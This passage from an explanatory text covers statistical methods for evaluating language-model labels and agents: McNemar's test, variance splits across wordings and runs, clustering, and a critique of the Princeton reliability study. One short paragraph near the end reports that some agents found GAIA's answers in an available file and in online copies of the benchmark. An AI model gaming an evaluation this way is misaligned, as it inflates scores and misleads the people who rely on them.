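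With the human labels, the Republican coefficient was negative, meaning that Republicans' tweets were less often uncivil. With labels from language models, including GPT-5.5, Gemma 4 and Llama 4, it was positive in all ten combinations of model and prompt. Eight of these results were statistically significant, so a researcher who used one of them without checking it against human labels would have reported a clear finding in the wrong direction.

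Switching between these models would not have exposed the error, because all ten combinations agreed on the sign. Their mistakes overlapped heavily, and the five best combinations all mislabeled the same 298 tweets. Agreement between different models is weaker evidence than it looks, since models with similar training may make the same errors.

Only RoBERTa, a much smaller and older type of language model, produced a coefficient that matched the human result. It had the advantage of being trained on some of the human labels, so it had learned what these particular coders counted as uncivil. The comparison doesn't show that RoBERTa identifies incivility better in general.

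The reversal also didn't occur on every task. In a study of threats in news articles, the models mostly disagreed about the size of an effect. In a study of political advertising, the best models came close to the human result.

*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found a similar dependence on the model. It had eight language models relabel Russian news reports from an earlier study, which had found that the reports credited officials more often for good economic news than for bad. OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B reproduced this significant effect, but several of the others did not.

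*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) suggests the problem is widespread. It covers 37 labeling tasks, 2,361 hypotheses, 13 million labels and 1.4 million regressions. Labels from language models led to the wrong statistical conclusion in 31% to 50% of cases, depending on the model. The configurations differed in more than the model, so these figures measure the combined risk from all the differences.

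A researcher can correct the estimate by having people label a random sample of the texts, measuring the model's errors on that sample and adjusting for them. On the tweets, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found that this brought every estimate to within about 0.02 of the human result but made the estimates much less precise. With 10% of the tweets labeled by hand, the corrected 95% confidence interval was 0.46 wide with the worst model and 0.30 with the best. Using the hand-labeled tweets alone gave an interval 0.25 wide.

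The same risk applies to reports about an agent's decisions. For example, a bank might use its agent's labels to study whether it escalates foreign customers more often than others. A model update could change the result even if the bank's customers had not changed.

### Testing an update on fixed cases

Developers test an update with a regression set, a fixed collection of cases that they rerun after each change to check that what used to work still does. For a triage agent, the set might contain 1,000 past alerts with frozen tool results and the correct decision for each. A random sample of alerts shows how the update will affect ordinary work. Developers should also add rare, serious cases, but score them separately because they would distort the average.

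The developer should save the model's full output as well as the extracted label. Otherwise, a change in formatting, like the one in GPT-4's code, could look like a change in judgment. Mixing the old and new models' runs also helps, as it does in a sweep of settings.

Suppose the old model gets 900 of the 1,000 alerts right and the new one gets 885. Sorting the alerts by both results gives this table:

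| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 870 | 30 |
| Old model wrong | 15 | 85 |

Accuracy has fallen by only 1.5 percentage points, from 90.0% to 88.5%, but 45 outcomes have changed. McNemar's test uses only these 45. If the two models were equally accurate, a changed outcome would be as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right, like the toss of a fair coin. With b changes for the worse and c for the better, the test statistic is

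(b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 15)² / (30 + 15) = 5.0

A value at least this large would occur by chance about 2.5% of the time (p ≈ 0.025), which is fairly good evidence that the new model is less accurate. This p-value is approximate. The exact coin-toss probability is p ≈ 0.036, which is better to report when few outcomes have changed.

The test is sensitive because the data are paired. A developer who treated 90.0% and 88.5% as results from two separate sets of 1,000 alerts would get p ≈ 0.28 and might conclude that accuracy had not changed. The paired data also give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points for the fall in accuracy.

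McNemar's test doesn't detect changes that balance out, and it doesn't count an alert that moves from one wrong label to another, so a report on an update should include the flip rate along with the p-value. Some flips would have occurred without any update, so the developer also needs to know how often the old model's labels change when it is rerun on the same alerts.

The developer should then read the 30 alerts that got worse. If they are scattered among minor cases, the bank might accept the update for other reasons. If 20 of them involve sanctioned companies, the bank probably should reject it, even if overall accuracy had improved.

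### Checking whether the model is still the same

A regression set shows whether decisions have changed, but a user may also want to know whether an interface still serves the same model. For example, a hosting company might have replaced the weights with a compressed version that costs less to run. The user can test for this by sampling many answers to the same prompts at two different times and comparing their distributions.

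For example, a user might ask a model 100 times to name a color, and repeat this a month later with the same settings:

| Answer | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 62 | 45 |
| Red | 25 | 30 |
| Any other color | 13 | 25 |

A chi-squared test compares these counts with the counts expected if both samples came from the same distribution. Here the statistic is 6.9 and p ≈ 0.03, which is some evidence of a change. A question with many plausible answers works better than a factual one, such as the capital of France, because almost any model will give the same answer to the factual one.

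Longer answers rarely repeat exactly, so the user needs a measure of how similar two texts are, such as the number of edits needed to turn one into the other. A permutation test works with any such measure. The user calculates how much the two months' answers differ on average, then shuffles all the answers into two random groups thousands of times, recalculating the difference each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the random groups differed at least as much as the real ones.

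For an open-weight model, the best reference is a sample of outputs from the user's own copy of the original weights. Customers of a closed model can only compare the interface's current outputs with its earlier ones, so they can detect a change made after their first sample but not a substitution made before it.

A significant difference could come from new weights, compression, a different sampler or a hidden instruction that the host adds to every prompt, and the test can't tell which. The model may also have changed even if the difference isn't significant, especially if a fault affects few requests. A fault that affected 0.8% of requests, as the first of Anthropic's did, could change the share of "blue" answers by at most 0.8 percentage points. Detecting a change of that size with 80% probability would take more than 50,000 answers in each sample.

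Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A user who tests every week and treats p < 0.05 as a warning has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if nothing changes (1 − 0.95^52). A stricter threshold reduces this risk, and so does confirming a warning with a new sample before acting.

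## Testing reproducibility and robustness in one experiment

A new wording or model version matters only if it changes an agent's decisions more often than rerunning the agent does. An evaluator therefore needs to measure reproducibility and robustness in the same experiment, on the same tasks and at about the same time.

### The baseline of chance disagreement

*CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a group of agents that rank possible diagnoses for patients with rare diseases. In what amounts to a placebo test, the experimenters removed, one at a time, agents that act only after the ranking and so can't affect it. The share of 624 patients whose correct diagnosis ranked first still changed by up to about 2.5 percentage points, because each test called the ranking agent again at temperature 0.3. In one comparison, the outcome changed for 57 patients (9%). If the experimenters had changed the ranking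 prompt instead, they might easily have credited the new prompt with a difference of this size.

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested how cosmetic changes to the computer environment affect agents. As a baseline, they ran each task three times in an unchanged environment. They then replaced two of those runs with runs in altered environments. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of tasks completed in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%, a statistically significant drop. With Kimi 2.5, it went from 35.7% to 35.5%. Without the baseline, Kimi's low completion rate would have made it look much more sensitive to the changes than Claude, but the rate was almost as low when nothing had changed.

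*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises developers to disregard any difference smaller than the spread between runs. This rule is sensible for comparing two single runs, but an evaluator who averages many runs can detect smaller differences, because averages vary less than individual runs.

### A crossed design

In a crossed design, the evaluator runs every task several times under every combination of conditions. A bank might test 100 alerts with five wordings, two effort levels and two model versions, running each combination five times, which makes 10,000 runs. As in the simpler tests, the evaluator should keep the tool results frozen and randomize the order of the runs.

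Varying one factor at a time takes fewer runs but can miss effects that occur only when factors change together. For example, a wording that works well with the old model version may work poorly with the new one. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) similarly argues that repeated runs, rewordings and tool failures interact in complex ways.

The bank also wants to learn different things about different factors. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats tasks and wordings as samples, because the evaluator wants conclusions that also hold for tasks and wordings outside the test. Models and temperatures are deliberate choices, so results for two model versions apply only to those two. Messing counts a change to the program around the model as a change of wording, because that program supplies the standing instructions and the tools.

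In a small test of agents in simulated public services, Kozachek and Srivastava ran every combination of two models, four rewordings and four scenarios ten times, for 320 runs. In the education scenario, all ten of the Qwen model's responses to one rewording included a statement that it needed an instruction, while none of its ten responses to another did. If the two rewordings had the same true rate, a split this extreme would occur in fewer than one in 90,000 such comparisons. With only one run of each rewording, the same difference could easily have arisen by chance.

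### Splitting the variance

Suppose the bank runs one alert many times under five wordings. The agent escalates it in 90% of runs under wordings A, B and C, 50% under D and 10% under E. If an escalation counts as 1 and a dismissal as 0, the variance between runs under a wording with escalation rate p is p(1 − p). The variance over all the runs has two parts:

total variance = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p between wordings

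| Wording | Escalation rate p | Chance: p(1 − p) | Wording: (p − 0.66)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.058 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.058 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.058 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.026 |
| E | 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.314 |
| Average | 0.66 | 0.122 | 0.102 |

The total variance is 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.224. Chance differences between identical runs account for 0.122 of this (54%), and the wording accounts for 0.102 (46%).

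Two runs with the same wording disagree 24% of the time, which is twice the chance part, and two runs with different wordings disagree 50% of the time. A test that compared only different wordings would therefore give a flip rate of 50%, although nearly half of that disagreement would occur without any rewording.

A real test has few runs per wording, so chance can make the agent seem to respond differently to different wordings even when it doesn't. If an agent escalates an alert 70% of the time under every wording, the escalation rates measured from five runs per wording will still have a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. To correct for this, the evaluator divides the variance between runs of the same wording by the number of runs per wording, then subtracts the result from the observed variance between wordings.

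An evaluator who runs each wording only once can't separate the effect of the wording from variation between runs. *Brittlebench* (2026) used a single run for each combination of question and prompt change, so it presents its estimate of the prompt's effect as an upper bound.

How the variance splits between prompts, repeated sampling and the choice of model also depends on what the evaluator measures. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that prompts explained 36% of the variance in output quality but only 4% of the variance in output quantity. Repeated sampling explained 11% of the variance in quality and 34% in quantity, and the choice of model explained most of the rest. A bank therefore can't assume that its triage agent has the same split as somebody else's agent.

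### When the average stays the same

A new wording can change many individual decisions without changing the average, as in the earlier example of two wordings with equal accuracy. Statisticians call this an interaction between task and wording.

In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects in 150 single-step tool-calling tasks. They ran three models on each task at temperature zero, ten times with the original request and five times with each of four slightly altered versions. One version collapsed extra spaces, and another added a reminder to use the tools when needed. Accuracy hardly differed between versions (80% to 82% for Gemini 3.5 Flash), but the tasks each model passed changed somewhat from version to version.

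The paper's headline result is that variation between wordings was 11 to 58 times as large as variation between identical runs. This comparison is misleading, because the figure for wordings describes individual tasks, while the figure for identical runs describes the overall score, in which individual changes largely cancel out. An appendix also gives the variation between identical runs on individual tasks. Squaring these standard deviations gives the approximate share of outcomes that differ between two runs:

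| Model (2026 test) | Outcomes that differ, same wording | Outcomes that differ, different wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.2% | 3.4% |

In this like-for-like comparison, wording affected Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini but had no visible effect on Llama 3.3 70B. The paper's advice to use fewer repeated runs and more rewordings may still be right for such tasks, but in a long trajectory chance can change the outcome at many more points.

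### What deterministic decoding changes

Suppose the bank makes its agent deterministic, and under each wording the agent now always makes the decision it previously made most often. It escalates the alert under A, B and C and dismisses it under E. Under D, where its decisions were evenly split, it might do either.

The chance part of the variance falls to zero, but the wording part rises from 0.102 to 0.16 if the agent escalates under D, or to 0.24 if it dismisses. The total in the second case is higher than the original 0.224, even though reruns of the same wording now always agree. Real agents won't follow this example exactly, because greedy decoding doesn't always produce the most common decision.

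*Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) found a similar increase in models that simulate people's opinions. It used complementary requests, whose answers should add up to one. With a Llama model, the average discrepancy was 0.184 when the experimenters paired single answers. Averaging repeated answers to each request removed some of the chance variation and lowered the discrepancy to 0.168, while greedy decoding raised it to 0.200.

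Deterministic decoding, using temperature zero and batch-invariant kernels, also had mixed effects on the computer-using agents that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested. The share of tasks completed in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a small Qwen model. Even with deterministic decoding, OpenCUA succeeded in 25.9% of individual runs but completed only 18.0% of tasks in all three, so something outside the model, presumably the computer environment, still differed between runs.

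### Dividing a fixed budget

If the bank wants to know how often the agent would escalate this alert under wordings like the five above, it can estimate the average rate from V wordings with R runs each. The variance of that estimate is

0.102 / V + 0.122 / (V × R)

With 100 runs in total, the second term is always 0.00122, so the precision depends on the number of wordings:

| Wordings | Runs of each | Standard error of the escalation rate |
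|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 23 points |
| 5 | 20 | 15 points |
| 20 | 5 | 8 points |
| 50 | 2 | 6 points |
| 100 | 1 | 5 points |

Running 100 wordings once each gives the most precise average, but it can't show how much of the variance is due to chance. Running 50 wordings twice each can show this, and the average is nearly as precise. If the bank will only ever use one wording, it should use all 100 runs to test that wording.

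The worst choice is to test one wording and apply the result to all of them. If the bank chose wording E, 100 runs would give an escalation rate of about 10% with a standard error of 3 points, far from the average of 66%. More runs would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Messing found this effect when language models judged contests between chatbots. With one judge and one wording, the usual 95% confidence interval contained the target value only 78% of the time at 2,000 contests per sample, although it worked reasonably well at 100.

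With N tasks instead of one, Messing's formula for the variance of the average becomes, in simplified form,

T / N + W / V + I / (N × V) + C / (N × V × R)

where T is the variance between tasks, W the variance between wordings, I their interaction and C chance. Extra runs reduce only the last term. Extra tasks reduce every term except W / V, and extra wordings reduce every term except T / N. Messing recommends a small crossed pilot to estimate the four variances before spending the rest of the budget.

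Messing tested this approach on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance, and the four wordings gave similar accuracies, from 83.9% to 85.3%. The best plan was to add questions first, then wordings once the questions ran out. Asking each question three times with one wording instead produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error for the same number of calls.

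A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses reached the length limit before giving an answer. Messing excluded this wording because it did not request the same answer format as the others. Counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%. Evaluators should therefore check what went wrong under each wording before reporting a large effect.

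Repeated runs also added little in a safety benchmark that used language models as judges. Using three wordings and three judges instead of one of each cut the projected standard error by 49%, but required nine times as many judgments. Using five wordings, three judges and eight runs of each combination cut it by only another 5%, and required 120 times as many judgments as a single run with one wording and one judge. These projections concern averages, so they don't apply to a bank that wants to find rare decisions or borderline alerts.

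### Errors cluster by task

Running an agent ten times on each of 50 alerts produces 500 results, but they are not independent, because if the agent gets an alert wrong once, it will probably get it wrong again. Treating the results as independent makes them look more precise than they are. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, standard errors that account for repeated runs can be more than three times as large as those that assume independence.

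*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) gives figures for an agent built on a Claude Sonnet model, which attempted 87 tasks five times each. The variance was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them, so differences between tasks made up 78% of the total. Statisticians call this share the intraclass correlation, ρ. With R runs per task, the number of results overstates the independent information by a factor of

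1 + (R − 1) × ρ = 1 + 4 × 0.78 = 4.1

The 435 runs therefore estimate the agent's performance on new tasks about as precisely as 106 independent runs would, and the naive standard error is half what it should be.

Clustering also limits how much repeated runs can improve precision. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found intraclass correlations from 0.59 to 0.95 for different models on a coding benchmark. Compared with a single run, even unlimited repeats would reduce the standard error of a score by only 23% at a correlation of 0.59 and 3% at 0.95. Doubling the number of tasks would reduce it by 29%.

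Some published benchmarks report uncertainty intervals that include only the variation between runs. Messing reanalyzed 17 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The published intervals did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighboring models in the ranking. After Messing included variation between tasks and between the programs that run the agents, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. The narrower intervals suit readers who care only about those 89 tasks run with the same program, but most readers want to know which model will do better on their own work.

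### The Princeton study

The study by Rabanser and colleagues, the Princeton group mentioned earlier, measures repeated runs, paraphrases and tool failures with the same agents and tasks. The final version, published in 2026, covers 15 models:

- **OpenAI:** GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, GPT-5.2 at two reasoning settings, and GPT-5.5
- **Google:** Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash
- **Anthropic:** Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7

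The agents worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. The airline part of τ-bench simulates customers who want to change or cancel bookings. The researchers used 26 of its 50 tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

Each agent attempted each task five times under identical conditions. The temperature was zero where the model supported that setting, and reasoning models ran at their default settings. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in a casual style, with abbreviations and typing errors. In other tests, the researchers made tools fail or changed the format of dates, field names and tool responses. They also asked each agent how confident it was in its work, and had GPT-4o check the records for broken rules.

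All scores range from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. In the table, p is the share of a task's runs that succeed, c is the agent's stated confidence, and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)² |
| Trajectory consistency | 1 − average difference between pairs of runs, calculated for the mix of actions and for their order |
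| Resource consistency | e^(−v), where v is the average of standard deviation / mean for cost, time and similar quantities |
| Robustness to paraphrases, faults or formats | Accuracy after the change / original accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | 1 − average of (c − y)² |
| Safety | 1 − share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations |

The consistency score is the average of outcome, trajectory and resource consistency, and the robustness score is the average of its three ratios. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

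### What the study found

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that over two years agents became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for every model, so agents that could complete a task often failed when they tried it again. They tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run, but in a different order.

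Models differed most clearly in their sensitivity to paraphrases on GAIA, where several lost a lot of accuracy. Most models scored close to 1 for robustness to faults and changed formats, but the fault test was mild. The software made 20% of tool calls fail, then retried each one up to three times, with chances of recovery of 30%, 50% and 70%. According to the published code outline, the agent saw a failure only if all three retries failed, which would happen in about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

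Larger models were generally better calibrated, safer and more robust, but smaller models were often equally or more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and therefore vary more. The test itself may also contribute, because the reasoning models ran at default settings instead of temperature zero, and because an agent that nearly always fails scores well on outcome consistency. On Princeton University's public leaderboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent succeeds 16.7% of the time but has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than that of ten of the other 14 agents.

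As of late November 2026, the newest models on the tracker were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all released between February and May. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The tracker has no results for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so it can't show whether the pattern still holds.

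The researchers also found that, in earlier versions of the test, one file available to the agents contained GAIA's correct answers, and some agents looked up the answers in online copies of the benchmark. The final version removes the answers from the file and blocks common sites that host copies. Earlier GAIA results may therefore overstate what the agents could do.

### The corrected consistency formula

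Readers should not compare the current consistency scores with those in early versions of the study. The earlier formula, still on Princeton University's *Methodology* page in March 2026, was

1 − s² / (p(1 − p))

where s² is the variance between a task's K runs, calculated by dividing by K − 1. For pass-or-fail results, s² always equals p(1 − p) × K / (K − 1) unless the runs are unanimous. With five runs, the fraction is therefore always 1.25 and the score is −0.25, which the software raised to zero. Every task without unanimous runs scored zero, so the measure was simply the share of unanimous tasks.

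| Successes in five runs | Earlier score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The correction can only raise a score. In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75% for 14 models under the earlier formula. The tracker now shows 55% to 87% for 15 models, but much of that increase comes from the change in formula.

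The corrected score still depends somewhat on the number of runs. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0, but it will score 0.2 on average with five runs and 0.1 with ten, because the runs rarely split evenly between success and failure.

The score is also a rescaled version of the chance part of the variance, because (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p). The tracker's scores range from 0.55 to 0.87. With an adjustment for the number of runs, these scores mean that two runs of a task under identical conditions have different outcomes about 28% of the time for the least consistent agent and 8% for the most consistent.

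### What the robustness ratio misses

The robustness measure compares only average accuracies, so it misses changes that cancel out, as does the spread between wordings. If a paraphrase turns 15 of 100 tasks from success to failure and 15 from failure to success, the ratio is 1, the best possible score, even though 30 outcomes have changed.

The number of changed outcomes also needs a baseline. For the least consistent agent on the tracker, about 28 outcomes in 100 would differ between two identical runs, so 30 changes after a paraphrase would be almost no evidence of sensitivity to wording. The same 30 changes would be strong evidence for the most consistent agent, since only about eight of its outcomes would differ between identical runs. A better measure would be the share of outcomes that change between the original and a paraphrase, minus the share that change between identical runs.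 The study's data should allow this calculation, since they include both kinds of run.

The cap at 1 also makes an agent look slightly sensitive when paraphrasing has no effect, because chance pushes the ratio above 1 about as often as below it and the cap lowers only the high values. In addition, the cap hides paraphrases that make a task easier. For example, one of the study's sample questions asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and a paraphrase asks for the population of Paris, which gives away the first step.

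### Limits and the capability objection

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and that the same model could have a different reliability profile if run in another program. They used a language model to judge safety, and its judgments may be unreliable. Their choice of measures is partly subjective, although they chose them before running the experiments. They also warn that testing at temperature zero may overstate the consistency of agents that need a higher temperature to be accurate.

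In the announcement, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that agents will reach 100% reliability in about three years, although extending the current slow trend in a straight line would take them there. They expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

A more fundamental objection is that separate reliability tests will become redundant as models become more capable, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this is true at 100% accuracy but argue that current agents are far from it, and that researchers will keep devising harder benchmarks. They estimate that agents doing high-stakes work without human review would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped being a concern. In early 2026, they did not think language-model agents were on track to reach that level.

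Agents with the same accuracy can differ widely in outcome consistency. An agent with 80% accuracy might always complete the same 80 tasks out of 100, for a score of 1, or have an 80% chance of completing each task, for a score of 0.36. At 99% accuracy, the lowest possible score is 0.96, so the measure adds little. But a bank that processes 10,000 alerts a day at 99% accuracy would still make 100 wrong decisions daily, and it could find and fix them more easily if they always involved the same kinds of alert.

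The objection is weaker for robustness, because an agent that is highly accurate on a benchmark's own wordings could still be much less accurate when customers word their requests differently.
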